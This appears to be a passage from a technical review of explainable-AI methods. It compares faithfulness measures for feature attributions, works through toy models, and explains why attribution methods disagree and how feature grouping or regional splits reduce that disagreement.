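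Even a mechanism that met all these demands would not determine which attribution is correct. The mechanism of f rules out an explanation that credits x1 with an effect independent of x2. But it does not determine how to divide the 3 that x1 and x2 add jointly, which is where occlusion and the Shapley value differ. Scoring attributions against a mechanism therefore requires a further rule for converting the mechanism into numbers. The alternative is to test an attribution directly against the model's behaviour, without a reference explanation.

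## What faithfulness means when its measures conflict

A measure of faithfulness checks an explanation against the model. For example, if an attribution gives x3 a contribution of 2, a researcher can reset x3 to its baseline and see whether the output falls by 2. Many such measures exist. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review, found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. Some of the measures assess other qualities, such as brevity or stability. Different measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

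### Three measures and the claims they test

Yeh and colleagues introduced infidelity in 2019 to score attributions. Let φ be the attribution and I a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input x. Then

INFD(φ) = E[ ( φ·I − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )² ],

where E is the average over the random changes and φ·I = φ1·I1 + … + φd·Id. The first term is the fall in output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the fall that occurs. Lower scores are better. In the three-feature model every input is 1 and every baseline value is 0, so removing a feature means subtracting 1 from it, and the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' attributions. An attribution is faithful in this sense if its numbers, added together, forecast what happens when the features change.

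DeYoung and colleagues proposed sufficiency and comprehensiveness in 2020 for text classifiers. Both score a rationale, which is a set R of features that an explanation names as important without giving them numbers. An attribution can be turned into a rationale by keeping only its k highest features. Let v(S) again be the output when only the features in S are present, and let N be the set of all features. Then

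SUFF(R) = f(x) − v(R),

COMP(R) = f(x) − v(N ∖ R).

Sufficiency tests whether the named features are enough to produce the output. It measures how much the output drops when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the named features. It measures how much the output drops when they are removed, so higher is better.

An explanation can do well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone with a past bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0, because the bankruptcy alone is enough for a refusal. But its comprehensiveness score is also 0, a complete failure, because the model would still refuse her without the bankruptcy.

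### Reversals in the three-feature model

Infidelity scores can even conflict with each other, because the formula doesn't specify which input changes to test. For f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3, the occlusion attribution (3, 3, 2) has an infidelity of 0 if the test removes one feature at random, because occlusion records exactly how much the output drops when each feature is removed. The attribution (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) is off by 1.5 for every removal and scores 2.25.

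Now suppose the test removes two features at random. The output falls by 3 when x1 and x2 are removed, and by 5 when either of the other two pairs is removed. Occlusion predicts falls of 6, 5 and 5, so its mean squared error is 3. The attribution (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) predicts 3, 5 and 5, so its error is 0.

| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed | Two removed | All three removed |
|---|---|---|---|
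| Occlusion (3, 3, 2) | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value (1.5, 1.5, 2) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Of the two explanations, only occlusion is perfectly faithful when one feature is removed, and only (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) is perfectly faithful when two are removed. They also disagree about which feature matters most. Shapley values are perfectly faithful only when all three features are removed, because they always add up to the whole difference from the baseline.

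The attribution gives x3 a value of 3.5, even though x3 adds exactly 2 to the output whatever the other features are. This happens because the test removes features in pairs. Removing x1 and x3 together lowers the output by 5, and the attribution gives x1 only 1.5, so x3 must get the remaining 3.5. An infidelity of 0 therefore guarantees that the attributions add up correctly for the removals in the test, but not that any single attribution describes its feature's effect.

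Sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank two explanations of the same model differently. An explanation that names only x3 has a sufficiency of 3 and a comprehensiveness of 2, while one that names only x1 has a sufficiency of 5 and a comprehensiveness of 3. Sufficiency favours x3, and comprehensiveness favours x1. The two measures rest on the same calculations as adding a feature alone and occlusion, so the earlier conflict between those methods reappears as a conflict between measures.

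*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which all three measures conflict. The model has four features and an output of 20, and adding a feature never lowers the output. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two measures use the top two features of each attribution.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
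|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is the best of the three on one measure. The example proves that reversals can happen in a well-behaved model, but it doesn't show how often they happen in practice.

### The choices inside a measure

Shanklin and colleagues also show where such measures differ, by writing each of them in a common form that they call the faithfulness functional. For an explanation e of the output at x,

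Faith(e) = A[ ℓ(ω) ], with ω drawn from ν.

The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with x. The assessment rule ℓ determines what counts in the explanation's favour in each comparison. The aggregation rule A combines the assessments into one score, usually by averaging. Higher scores are better.

Infidelity can be reconstructed by drawing a random change I and comparing x with x′ = x − I. The assessment is −(f(x) − f(x′) − φ·(x − x′))², and the aggregation is the mean. The result is infidelity with its sign reversed, so it ranks every pair of explanations as infidelity does. Shanklin and colleagues require every reconstruction to match the original measure's rankings in this way. They also require that the comparisons be chosen without using the model's outputs, that the assessment use model outputs only at x and x′, and that a better result in one comparison never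 lower the total.

They reconstruct eight measures in this way.

| Measure | Altered input | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random change to the input | A small squared gap between predicted and observed change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random set of features, of fixed size, at baseline | Observed falls that rise and fall with the summed attributions | Correlation |
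| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A large fall | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | More and more of the top features replaced | A large fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features (PGI) | Noise added to the top features | A large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features kept | A small fall | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored to a blurred copy | A high output | Mean |
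| Prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) | Noise added to all but the top features | A small change in either direction | Mean |

The first two measures test an attribution's numbers. The next three test whether the output depends on the highest-ranked features, and the last three test whether those features are enough to maintain the output.

The reversal between occlusion and (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) comes from the comparisons alone, since the assessment and aggregation stayed the same. Changing the assessment and aggregation also matters. When one feature is removed, occlusion has a faithfulness correlation of 1 and the Shapley value has −1, and the signs swap when two are removed. The values are this extreme because x1 and x2 are interchangeable, which leaves only two distinct points to correlate. Still, the Shapley value's infidelity was 1.5 on both tests, while its correlation goes from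 the worst possible score to the best.

The functional makes these choices explicit without settling them. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general requirement of faithfulness is underspecified, and they use the example of refused loans to show how a particular setting can narrow the choice. Their scheme leaves out tests that retrain the model and, because it considers only outputs, tests of the model's internal mechanism. It therefore can't show that every dispute about faithfulness has this form.

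### Conflicts on real models

*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compared PGI, ablation and bottleneck distance on five tabular datasets, with a logistic regression and a neural network for each dataset. The explanations came from integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, each with four baselines, and the researchers added random numbers as a control. Ablation disturbs features in order of importance and records how quickly the model's performance declines. Bottleneck distance scores a set of explanations by its overall similarity to the sets from other methods. If all three measures tracked faithfulness, they would rank the explanations similarly, but the rank correlations showed little consensus.

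The rankings depended heavily on the settings of a single measure. On a dataset of spam emails, the baseline for integrated gradients that scored best on PGI changed with the number of top features disturbed. It was a set of cases from the opposite class for up to 11 features, a sample of the training data for 12 to 41, and the median of each feature above that. With one kind of noise, the random numbers scored better on PGI than the explanations that used the median baseline. Rawal and colleagues also found that random explanations scored rather well on PGI and PGU in a comparison of seven explanation methods on four datasets.

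The largest comparison, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024), scored 17 methods with 20 measures, 11 of them for faithfulness and the rest for stability or complexity, on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. For each method, it tested whether measures of the same quality gave more similar ranks than random rankings would. On images, the measures agreed in a large majority of cases for KernelSHAP and two related methods. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, they agreed significantly better than random in only about 27% of cases. That figure averages over all three qualities, and a small set of measures can agree somewhat and still fail a significance test, so the measures weren't necessarily useless in the other 73%. But a researcher who reports one or two measures for these methods could easily have got a different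 ranking by choosing others.

Agreement between measures didn't guarantee that they were good, either. The three measures of complexity agreed almost perfectly with one another, but Klein and colleagues suspect that all three are wrong about images. The measures treat every pixel separately, so they score a compact highlighted region as more complex than a scatter of single pixels, although a person would see the compact region as simpler.

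Explanations in words show the same problem. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) applied two faithfulness measures to language models' explanations of their answers to commonsense questions. The measures gave opposite results on 48% of the explanations on average, ranging from 36% to 54% across four models. Two measures that each passed half the explanations at random would disagree 50% of the time, but the proper comparison depends on how often each measure actually passes an explanation.

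### Strange inputs and retrained models

Faithfulness is hard to measure partly because removing features creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. A photograph with half its pixels blacked out may get a low score because those pixels contained the evidence the classifier relied on, or because the altered picture is so unlike the training photographs. This mismatch, called distribution shift, affects nearly all of the eight measures in the table.

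ROAR (remove and retrain), a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with this by retraining. It removes from every image the features that the explanations rank highest, trains a new network on the altered images, and records how far its accuracy falls. A large fall counts in the explanations' favour. By this test, many popular methods did no better than choosing the features at random.

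In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues argue that this result partly reflects a flaw in the test. A new network can learn from information that the original one ignored. In the earlier example of g = 3·x1 + 2·x3, where x1 and x2 always had the same value in the data, a correct explanation ranks x1 first. If a researcher removes x1 and retrains, the new model can use x2 and predict just as well, so the correct explanation fails the test.

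They also identify a problem with how ROAR handles negative attributions. It removes the features with the highest attributions first, so those with strongly negative attributions remain. These features are often highly informative, because evidence for another class can also help to identify the right one. When the researchers removed 90% of the features in this order from a set of images, the features left in a photograph of a kite still revealed the object. When they instead removed features by the absolute size of their attributions, accuracy fell to 6% below that of random removal, as one would expect of a good explanation.

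Their remedy is to keep the top features instead of removing them, and to retrain only the network's last layer. This is about a hundred times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the original network intact. Even so, any retraining means the test no longer examines quite the same model, and skipping it means testing the model on inputs unlike its training data.

### Testing the measures

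When measures conflict, one can test which are reliable. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) describes two earlier attempts. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues devised three sanity checks and judged two measures unreliable. In 2023, Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, which scores measures against a list of conditions for good measurement. Of the ten measures they tested, even the best, a measure related to the area over the perturbation curve, fell short of a perfect score.

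Both attempts assume their conditions are the right ones, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the two sets differ. Consistency is also not enough, because on the three-feature model, infidelity with one removal and infidelity with two removals are both exact and perfectly repeatable, yet they give opposite rankings.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested faithfulness measures against a known answer. They trained decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no checks, on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. Because a tree's checks are visible, the researchers could build explanations they regarded as perfect. Each explanation consisted of the pixels the tree checked on the way to its output, weighted by impurity, which measures how mixed the training cases are at each check. The researchers then used four measures to score the explanations for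 2,000 further images.

| Measure | Score they take as perfect | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region perturbation (area over the perturbation curve) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate (a correlation that alters one region at a time) | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

The paper concludes that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use. It reports that all four did worse on textured backgrounds, where blacked-out areas look less natural, though region perturbation did only slightly worse. The drop in the two correlations is decent evidence that strange inputs distort the scores.

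The claim that a perfect explanation should have had perfect scores is much weaker. Suppose a tree for the function 3·x1·x2 splits on x1 first, then on x2 if x1 is 1. If all four input combinations are equally common, the outputs 0 and 3 are mixed three to one at the first split and one to one at the second, so impurity gives x1 and x2 different weights. Yet when both inputs are 1, resetting either to 0 lowers the output by 3, and a tree that split on x2 first would compute the same function with the weights reversed. The weights describe how the tree was built, which doesn't imply that they should predict changes in the output, as infidelity tests.

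Another problem with region perturbation is that a score of 1 may be out of reach for any explanation. The score is the average drop in the model's output as features are removed, including the starting point, where none has been removed. For the three-feature model, rescaled so that its full output is 1, the best possible removal order scores only 0.65.

So the decision-tree test shifts the problem of missing ground truth from judging attributions to judging the measures. To grade the measures, the researchers first had to decide what a correct attribution was, which was the question the measures were supposed to settle.

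Other tests assume less. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* starts with attributions for a logistic regression (each coefficient times the input value) and shuffles a growing share of them between cases. An explanation taken from another case should generally be worse than the case's own, so a good measure should decline steadily as the share grows. Only ablation did. Bottleneck distance barely changed until half the explanations had been shuffled, and PGI did not change consistently in one direction.

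This test requires only a set of explanations that nearly everyone would accept as worse than another set, not agreement on the exact contribution of each feature. It would work equally well with contributions relative to the average case, for example. The test is enough to cast doubt on PGI with the settings used there, but not to choose between two measures that both pass, such as two versions of infidelity that each penalise shuffled explanations but favour different unshuffled ones.

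### Predicting the model from the features named

Rawal and colleagues propose a measure called AXE, which avoids both altered inputs and reference explanations. They base it on three principles:

- Local contextualization: a measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the case changes.
- Model relativism: a measure should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes.
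- On-manifold evaluation: the score should depend only on how the model behaves on realistic data, not on what it does with artificial inputs.

AXE scores a set of explanations, one for each case in a dataset, as follows:

1. Take the explanation of one case and pick the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs.
2. Find the k cases in the dataset that are closest to this one on those n features alone.
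3. Look up the model's outputs for these neighbours and use them to guess its output for the original case.
4. Do this for every case, each time with that case's own explanation. The score is the share of correct guesses.

The idea is that an important feature separates the cases the model accepts from those it rejects. Suppose a model outputs 1 whenever the first of two features is positive and ignores the second. For a case at (2, 2), the model outputs 1 for nearly all the neighbours on the first feature, so an explanation that names this feature scores close to 1. The neighbours on the second feature are evenly split between the two outputs, so an explanation that names it scores about 0.5. PGI works less well here. If the noise is too small to push the first feature below zero, the output doesn't change and both explanations score 0. If the noise is large enough, many of the altered cases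 are unrealistic.

Rawal and colleagues use AXE to rank four methods that give conflicting explanations of one prediction of diabetes. With four features and five neighbours, SHAP scores 1.0, integrated gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4.

Their main test uses models built to hide discrimination. On realistic data, each model uses only a protected feature, such as race or gender, to make its decisions. On the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, it switches to one or two harmless features, called foils, so these methods rank the foils as most important. The researchers hand-wrote explanations that put the protected feature, a foil or some other feature first. A measure passes if it gives higher scores to explanations that put the protected feature first than to those that put a foil first.

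AXE passed in all ten combinations of model and dataset, while PGI failed in three and PGU in seven. AXE's margins were wide, with scores of at least 0.955 for the true explanations and at most 0.765 for the foils. PGI did worse than its three failures suggest, because passing depended only on the comparison with the foils. On all four models for the COMPAS data, PGI scored explanations that named some other feature above the true ones.

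This is good evidence that AXE resists one known attack. The test was possible because the right answer was known in advance, and that answer was especially simple, since a single feature decided the output on real inputs. AXE's success also depends partly on the on-manifold principle, which excludes the model's behaviour on artificial inputs. The foils do control these models' outputs on such inputs, so PGI is detecting real behaviour. That behaviour is a distraction for an auditor asking how the model treated actual defendants, but someone who wants to know how the model would handle very unusual cases needs to see it.

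AXE can be written in the form that Shanklin and colleagues use. It makes comparisons with real neighbours, assesses whether the model gives a neighbour the same output, and aggregates the results by majority vote. It is therefore another choice of the same three parts, with its own standard, which is that an explanation should identify the features that best predict the model's output.

The features that best predict the output need not be those the model uses. For example, a model might output 1 if exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, with all four combinations equally common. Neither feature predicts the output by itself, so an explanation that names only x1 scores about 0.5. If a third feature, which the model ignores, matches the output in 90% of cases whatever x1 and x2 are, an explanation that names only that feature scores about 0.9. Rawal and colleagues suggest combining the scores for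 every possible n, but a simple average still favours the wrong explanation. Ranking the unused feature first and x1 second gives an average of 0.93, while ranking x1 and x2 first gives 0.83. A foil that closely tracked the protected feature would cause the same problem in the test for hidden discrimination.

AXE also uses only the set of top features from an attribution, so its score does not depend on whether a feature counts for or against the output. It requires a measure of distance between cases and a number of neighbours, although Rawal and colleagues found that results broadly agreed for one, three, five and nine neighbours.

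Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, restate the case for AXE without a new experiment. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently inside. The paper strengthens model relativism by holding that a measure should favour different explanations for two such models when their internal workings differ. AXE uses only the models' outputs on the data, so it can do this only if those outputs differ somewhere. On data where x1 and x2 always match, it gives any explanation the same score for f and for the earlier g = 3·x1 + 2·x3, although only f uses x2.

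## Why methods disagree and when the disagreement disappears

For the three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3, all the methods in the first table give x3 a contribution of 2. They differ only in how they treat the 3 that x1 and x2 contribute jointly. Functional decomposition, a tool from statistics, separates any model into the effects of single features and the effects of features acting jointly. Researchers have used it to work out why explanations disagree and how to remove the disagreement.

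### Splitting a model into effects and interactions

A functional decomposition writes a model as a sum of terms, one for each set of features:

f(x) = f∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

The constant f∅ is the output when every feature is absent. Each fᵢ is the effect of a single feature, each fᵢⱼ is an interaction between two, and the sum continues up to a term for all the features at once. To find the term for a set S, take the output v(S) when only the features in S are present and subtract the terms for all smaller sets inside S:

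f_S(x) = v(S) − Σ f_T(x), with the sum over every T strictly inside S.

With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the three-feature model has only two nonzero terms at the input (1, 1, 1), which are 2 for x3 and 3 for the interaction between x1 and x2. A model without interaction terms is called additive.

The terms depend on the values that replace the absent features. Suppose a method draws these values from data in which each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and averages the outputs. The constant is now 1.75, x1 and x2 each have an effect of 0.75, x3 has an effect of 1, and the interaction is only 0.75. So x1 has an effect of its own under this reference but none under the baseline of zeros, although the formula is the same. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* that functional decompositions are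 far from unique.

### How methods divide an interaction

*GRANITE* writes many attribution methods in one form. The attribution for feature i is

φᵢ = fᵢ + Σ w_S · f_S,

where the sum runs over every set S that contains i and at least one other feature. The weight w_S is the share of that interaction which feature i receives. The table applies the three standard choices to the three-feature model, with both of the references above.

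| Treatment of interactions | Weight | Examples | Baseline of zeros | Average over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: leave them out | 0 | Adding a feature alone; partial dependence | (0, 0, 2) | (0.75, 0.75, 1) |
| Partial: share them equally | 1/\|S\| | Shapley value | (1.5, 1.5, 2) | (1.125, 1.125, 1) |
| Full: give each feature the whole | 1 | Occlusion; permutation importance | (3, 3, 2) | (1.5, 1.5, 1) |

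Partial dependence fixes one feature and averages the output over the data for the rest. Permutation importance scrambles one feature, leaves the rest unchanged, and measures how much changes as a result. The equal shares in the middle row follow from axioms, whose merits are a separate matter. The two columns of results also differ, since the Shapley value ranks x3 first when the baseline is zeros and x1 and x2 first when it is the average.

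If two methods use the same reference, their single-feature terms cancel when one attribution is subtracted from the other. This gives the first theorem in *GRANITE*:

φᵢ(method A) − φᵢ(method B) = Σ (w_S for A − w_S for B) · f_S.

Only interactions remain on the right, so the difference is zero without them. The total disagreement is the squared gap between the full and the pure attributions, averaged over the data and summed over the features. If the features are independent, it equals the variance of the interaction terms, with each term counted once for every feature in it. In the last column of the table, the interaction is always 0.75 or −0.75, and its variance is 0.5625. Two features share it, so the total disagreement is 1.125.

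Some methods divide interactions in other ways. LIME with equal weights and the Shapley value both give each feature half of a product of two on-off features. For a product of three, LIME gives each feature a quarter, while the Shapley value gives each a third. Integrated gradients accounts for how quickly the output grows with each feature. For x1²·x2 at (1, 1), it gives x1 two-thirds and x2 one-third, while the Shapley value gives them half each. These methods still agree with the others on an additive model, because it has no interactions to divide.

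The plain gradient does not fit this scheme because it measures sensitivity. In Koenen and Wright's squared-term example, it differs from the feature's contribution even without any interaction. The theorem therefore cannot explain all of the observed disagreement. For instance, removing every interaction would not close the gap that Krishna and colleagues found between the plain gradient and integrated gradients. *GRANITE* attributes disagreement solely to interactions and feature distributions, but this is partly a matter of definition, because it counts two explanations as disagreeing only if they handle one or the other differently.

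### How methods fill in absent features

Two common types of method fill in absent features from data. Marginal methods draw the absent values from the whole dataset, regardless of the values of the present features. Conditional methods draw them only from cases that match the present features. If a model uses age and years of work experience, a marginal method may test the model on a twenty-year-old with thirty years of experience. A conditional method avoids such inputs, but it also credits each feature with what it reveals about the others.

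*GRANITE* illustrates both sources of disagreement with a model of four features, 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4. X1 varies around 0, and X2 and X3 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X4 follows a normal distribution centred on the value of X3, so the two are correlated.

The interaction causes the conflict over X1. The pure effect of X1 is 0, because X2 is as often negative as positive and the product averages to 0, while its full effect is 3·x1·x2. Correlation causes the conflict over X4, which has no interactions. The pure effect of X4 is 2·x4 under the marginal approach and 2·x4 + E[X3 | X4 = x4] under the conditional one. The extra term is the expected value of X3 given X4, which is about 0.76 at x4 = 1 because a high X4 makes X3 more likely to be 1. The attributions for X4 are therefore 2 and about 2.76, and the difference is an effect of X3 credited to X4.

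Another theorem in the paper generalises this. If two methods treat interactions in the same way but one is conditional and the other marginal, the difference between their attributions is itself an attribution, computed for the function

δ(x, S) = E[ (r − 1) · f(x_S, X₋S) ].

Here the average is over the values X₋S of the absent features in the whole dataset, and r is the factor by which knowing the present features makes those values more or less likely. If the features are independent, r is always 1 and the difference is zero.

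Correlation can also bring back the first kind of disagreement in a model with no interactions. Take g = 3·x1 + 2·x3 at x1 = x3 = 1, in data where each feature is 1 half the time and the two match in 90% of cases. With marginal filling, x1 gets 1.5 whether a method leaves interactions out, shares them or counts them in full. With conditional filling, it gets 2.3, 1.3 or 0.3, respectively. Once x1 is known, x3 can usually be guessed, so the order in which the features are revealed changes their scores even though the model only adds them. An additive model therefore guarantees agreement only if the features are independent or the methods ignore their correlation.

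### One explanation that every measure prefers

The best argument for a single optimal explanation starts from the additive case, where groups of features don't interact. In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) score groups of features, such as patches of an image, instead of single features. They prove that interactions between groups cause disagreements both among explanation methods and among faithfulness measures. Without these interactions, one explanation is optimal by all the faithfulness measures they cover. The methods they discuss include occlusion, SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients.

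Suppose the model is a constant plus one function for each group, so that f(x) = c + g₁(group 1) + g₂(group 2) + … Switching group j from its baseline to its actual values then changes the output by the same amount, aⱼ, whatever values the other groups take. A method therefore assigns aⱼ to group j whether it adds the group first, removes it last or averages over all orders.

The measures then agree too. Removing any set of whole groups lowers the output by exactly the sum of their aⱼ, so this attribution has an infidelity of 0 however many groups the test removes. Among explanations that name k groups, the one naming those with the largest aⱼ is best on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, because removing those groups lowers the output the most and keeping only them lowers it the least. The reversals in the previous section, where each explanation scored best on a different measure,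 therefore cannot happen.

This is a considerable achievement because it requires neither a ground truth nor a decision about which measure to trust. But it depends on the tests removing whole groups. If {x1, x2} is a group in the three-feature model, a test that removes x1 alone again raises the question of how to divide the 3. Some measures also can't distinguish the optimal attribution from others. Comprehensiveness, for example, gives the same score to every attribution that ranks the groups in the same order.

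The argument does not apply to measures that don't remove features, such as AXE. Even when a model is additive, AXE can rank a feature the model doesn't use above one it does, if the unused feature happens to predict the output.

Few models are already divided into additive groups, so someone has to find the groups. Laberge and Ahmad's algorithm, AGREED, finds them adaptively by grouping columns of a table or pixels of an image, and they report that it reduces disagreement on both kinds of data. The model h = 3·x1·x2 + x2·x3 + 2·x3 illustrates why merging helps. Its output at (1, 1, 1) is 6, and its two interactions overlap at x2. The interaction between x1 and x2 is stronger, so these are the natural features to merge.

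| Groups | Added alone | Shapley value | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2 and x3 separate | (0, 0, 2) | (1.5, 2, 2.5) | (3, 4, 3) |
| x1 and x2 merged | (3, 2) | (3.5, 2.5) | (4, 3) |
| All three merged | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before x1 and x2 are merged, occlusion ranks x2 first and the other two methods rank x3 first. After the merge, all three rank the merged group first, and their numbers differ by at most 1. The weak interaction between x2 and x3 remains but no longer affects the ranking.

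The contribution of a group of features can be enough to answer a practical question. One of Laberge and Ahmad's image examples concerns whether a classifier relies on context, such as a fence or branches. If the animal's pixels interact strongly with one another but hardly at all with the background, the contribution of the background as a whole answers the question, and there is no need for the contentious step of dividing credit among the animal's pixels.

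Grouping can also deal with correlation. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) develops Shapley-type values for groups and uses them to unify marginal and conditional explanations. If correlated features are in the same group and the groups are independent of one another, knowing one group's values gives no information about the rest, so the marginal and conditional ways of filling in an absent group give the same result. In the example of g above, merging x1 and x3 gives the pair 2.5 under every method. Full agreement may therefore require merging both interacting and correlated features, which makes the groups larger.

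### Dividing the data into regions

Laberge and colleagues had earlier worked on a different remedy, which keeps the features separate and divides the data. They start from a model that outputs x0 if x1 is at least 0, and x2 otherwise. Over the whole dataset, partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance disagree strongly about how important x1 is. But x1 matters only because it determines which of the other two features the model outputs. The model is additive among the cases where x1 is at least 0 and among those where it is negative, so the methods agree when they explain the two groups separately.

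Their algorithm, the FD-Tree, finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries different thresholds on the features that interact most and chooses the split that leaves the least interaction within the two resulting regions. The explanation methods then use only cases from the same region as their reference. The researchers prove that the average squared gap between the local attributions of any two of the three methods is a valid measure of how far a model is from additive. This measure is zero whenever the model is additive throughout the region. An FD-Tree can therefore choose its splits by minimising disagreement.

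The researchers trained 60 random forests and gradient-boosted tree models on six datasets and fitted 540 FD-Trees with up to three levels of splits. Splitting the data into regions can reduce disagreement simply because the model's output varies less within each region, which shrinks all the attributions. Even trees with random splits reduced disagreement for this reason. The researchers therefore also compared FD-Trees with ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output, which shrink the attributions as much as possible. Those trees produced the smallest attributions but reduced disagreement less, which is convincing evidence that FD-Trees do more than shrink the attributions.

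The regions can also be informative. For one model, which predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, permutation importance across the whole dataset ranked "working day" second among the features, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every FD-Tree for this dataset split first on whether it was a working day. The separate explanations for the regions showed that the effect of the hour peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, which a single ranking of features would not have shown.

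*GRANITE* extends the method to correlation by searching for regions in which conditional and marginal explanations match. The table shows the percentage of the original disagreement that remained on test data after one, two and three levels of splits, for its gradient-boosted model of the same bicycle data. Three levels produce at most eight regions.

| Explanations compared | Source of disagreement | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
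|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects on single predictions | Interactions | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Full and pure importance for accuracy | Interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Conditional and marginal effects on single predictions | Correlation | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| Conditional and marginal importance for accuracy | Correlation | 26% | 6% | 3% |

A random forest and a neural network gave similar figures. Some of the drop in disagreement in the single-prediction rows probably reflects smaller attributions, for the reason Laberge and colleagues identified. Even so, dividing the data into a handful of regions removed most of the disagreement on this dataset, which has ten features and a strong division between working days and other days.

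### Agreement on different answers

Both remedies eliminate the disagreement on the three-feature model. If x1 and x2 form a group, every method assigns 3 to the group and 2 to x3. If the explanation covers only the region where x2 = 1, the baseline must also lie in that region, so it becomes (0, 1, 0). In moving from this baseline to (1, 1, 1), changing x1 raises the output by 3 and changing x3 raises it by 2, in either order.

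| Remedy | Baseline | Attribution that every method gives |
|---|---|---|
| Group x1 with x2 | (0, 0, 0) | 3 for the group, 2 for x3 |
| Region where x2 = 1 | (0, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 2) |
| Region where x1 = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2) |

Each row has unanimous agreement, but the rows would contradict one another if they answered the same question. In the second row x1 contributes 3 and x2 nothing, and in the third it is the other way round. The rows answer different questions because each compares the case with a different one. The first compares it with a case that had none of the features, and leaves open what x1 and x2 did individually. The second explains why it differs from a case that already had x2 but lacked x1 and x3, and the third explains why it differs from one that already had x1.

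Minimising disagreement cannot determine which of these questions to ask. The model is symmetric in x1 and x2, so if the two features have the same distribution in the data, splitting on either one removes all the disagreement. An algorithm has to break the tie arbitrarily, and its choice determines whether x1 is responsible for 3 or for nothing. Something similar can happen with real data. Laberge and colleagues report that the FD-Trees for bicycle rentals all split first on the working day but differed in their later splits.

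Methods can end up agreeing on a value that none of them gave at first. In the model 3·X1·X2 + X3 + 2·X4, the pure effect of X4 at x4 = 1 was 2 by the marginal approach and about 2.76 by the conditional one. Suppose the case has x3 = 1 and the tree splits on X3. In the region where X3 is 1, the average of X4 is also 1, so both approaches give x4 = 1 an effect of 0. This is correct as a comparison with other cases in the region, but it doesn't show that 0 was the right answer to the original question, or that the marginal approach's original value of 2 was wrong.

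A regional comparison is sometimes better. If someone wants to know about working days, it is more useful to compare rentals on a Tuesday with those on other working days than with a mixture of working days and weekends. Disagreement also falls, but that isn't what makes the comparison better, since the same fall would have occurred with a region that nobody had any reason to ask about.

### What agreement costs

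Putting every feature into one group leaves no between-group interactions in any model. That group then accounts for the whole difference from the baseline, so every method agrees, but the explanation is worthless. The optimality theorem is therefore useful only when the features can be split into small groups that hardly interact. Overlapping interactions make such a split difficult. In the model x1·x2 + x2·x3 + x3·x4, for example, each interaction involves only two features, but exact agreement requires all four to be in one group. An image classifier in which every patch interacts slightly with its neighbours would have the same problem on a larger scale, so in practice one has to choose a threshold below which to ignore interactions.

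Even for a small group, the group's contribution doesn't show how each feature in it affects the output. For example, three models might all add 3 to the output when x1 and x2 are both 1. The first does so only if both features are 1, the second if at least one is, and the third whenever x1 is 1. The group {x1, x2} gets 3 in every case, but resetting x1 to 0 would lower the output by 3 in the first and third models and leave it unchanged in the second. Laberge and Ahmad themselves ask how to interpret a group's contribution.

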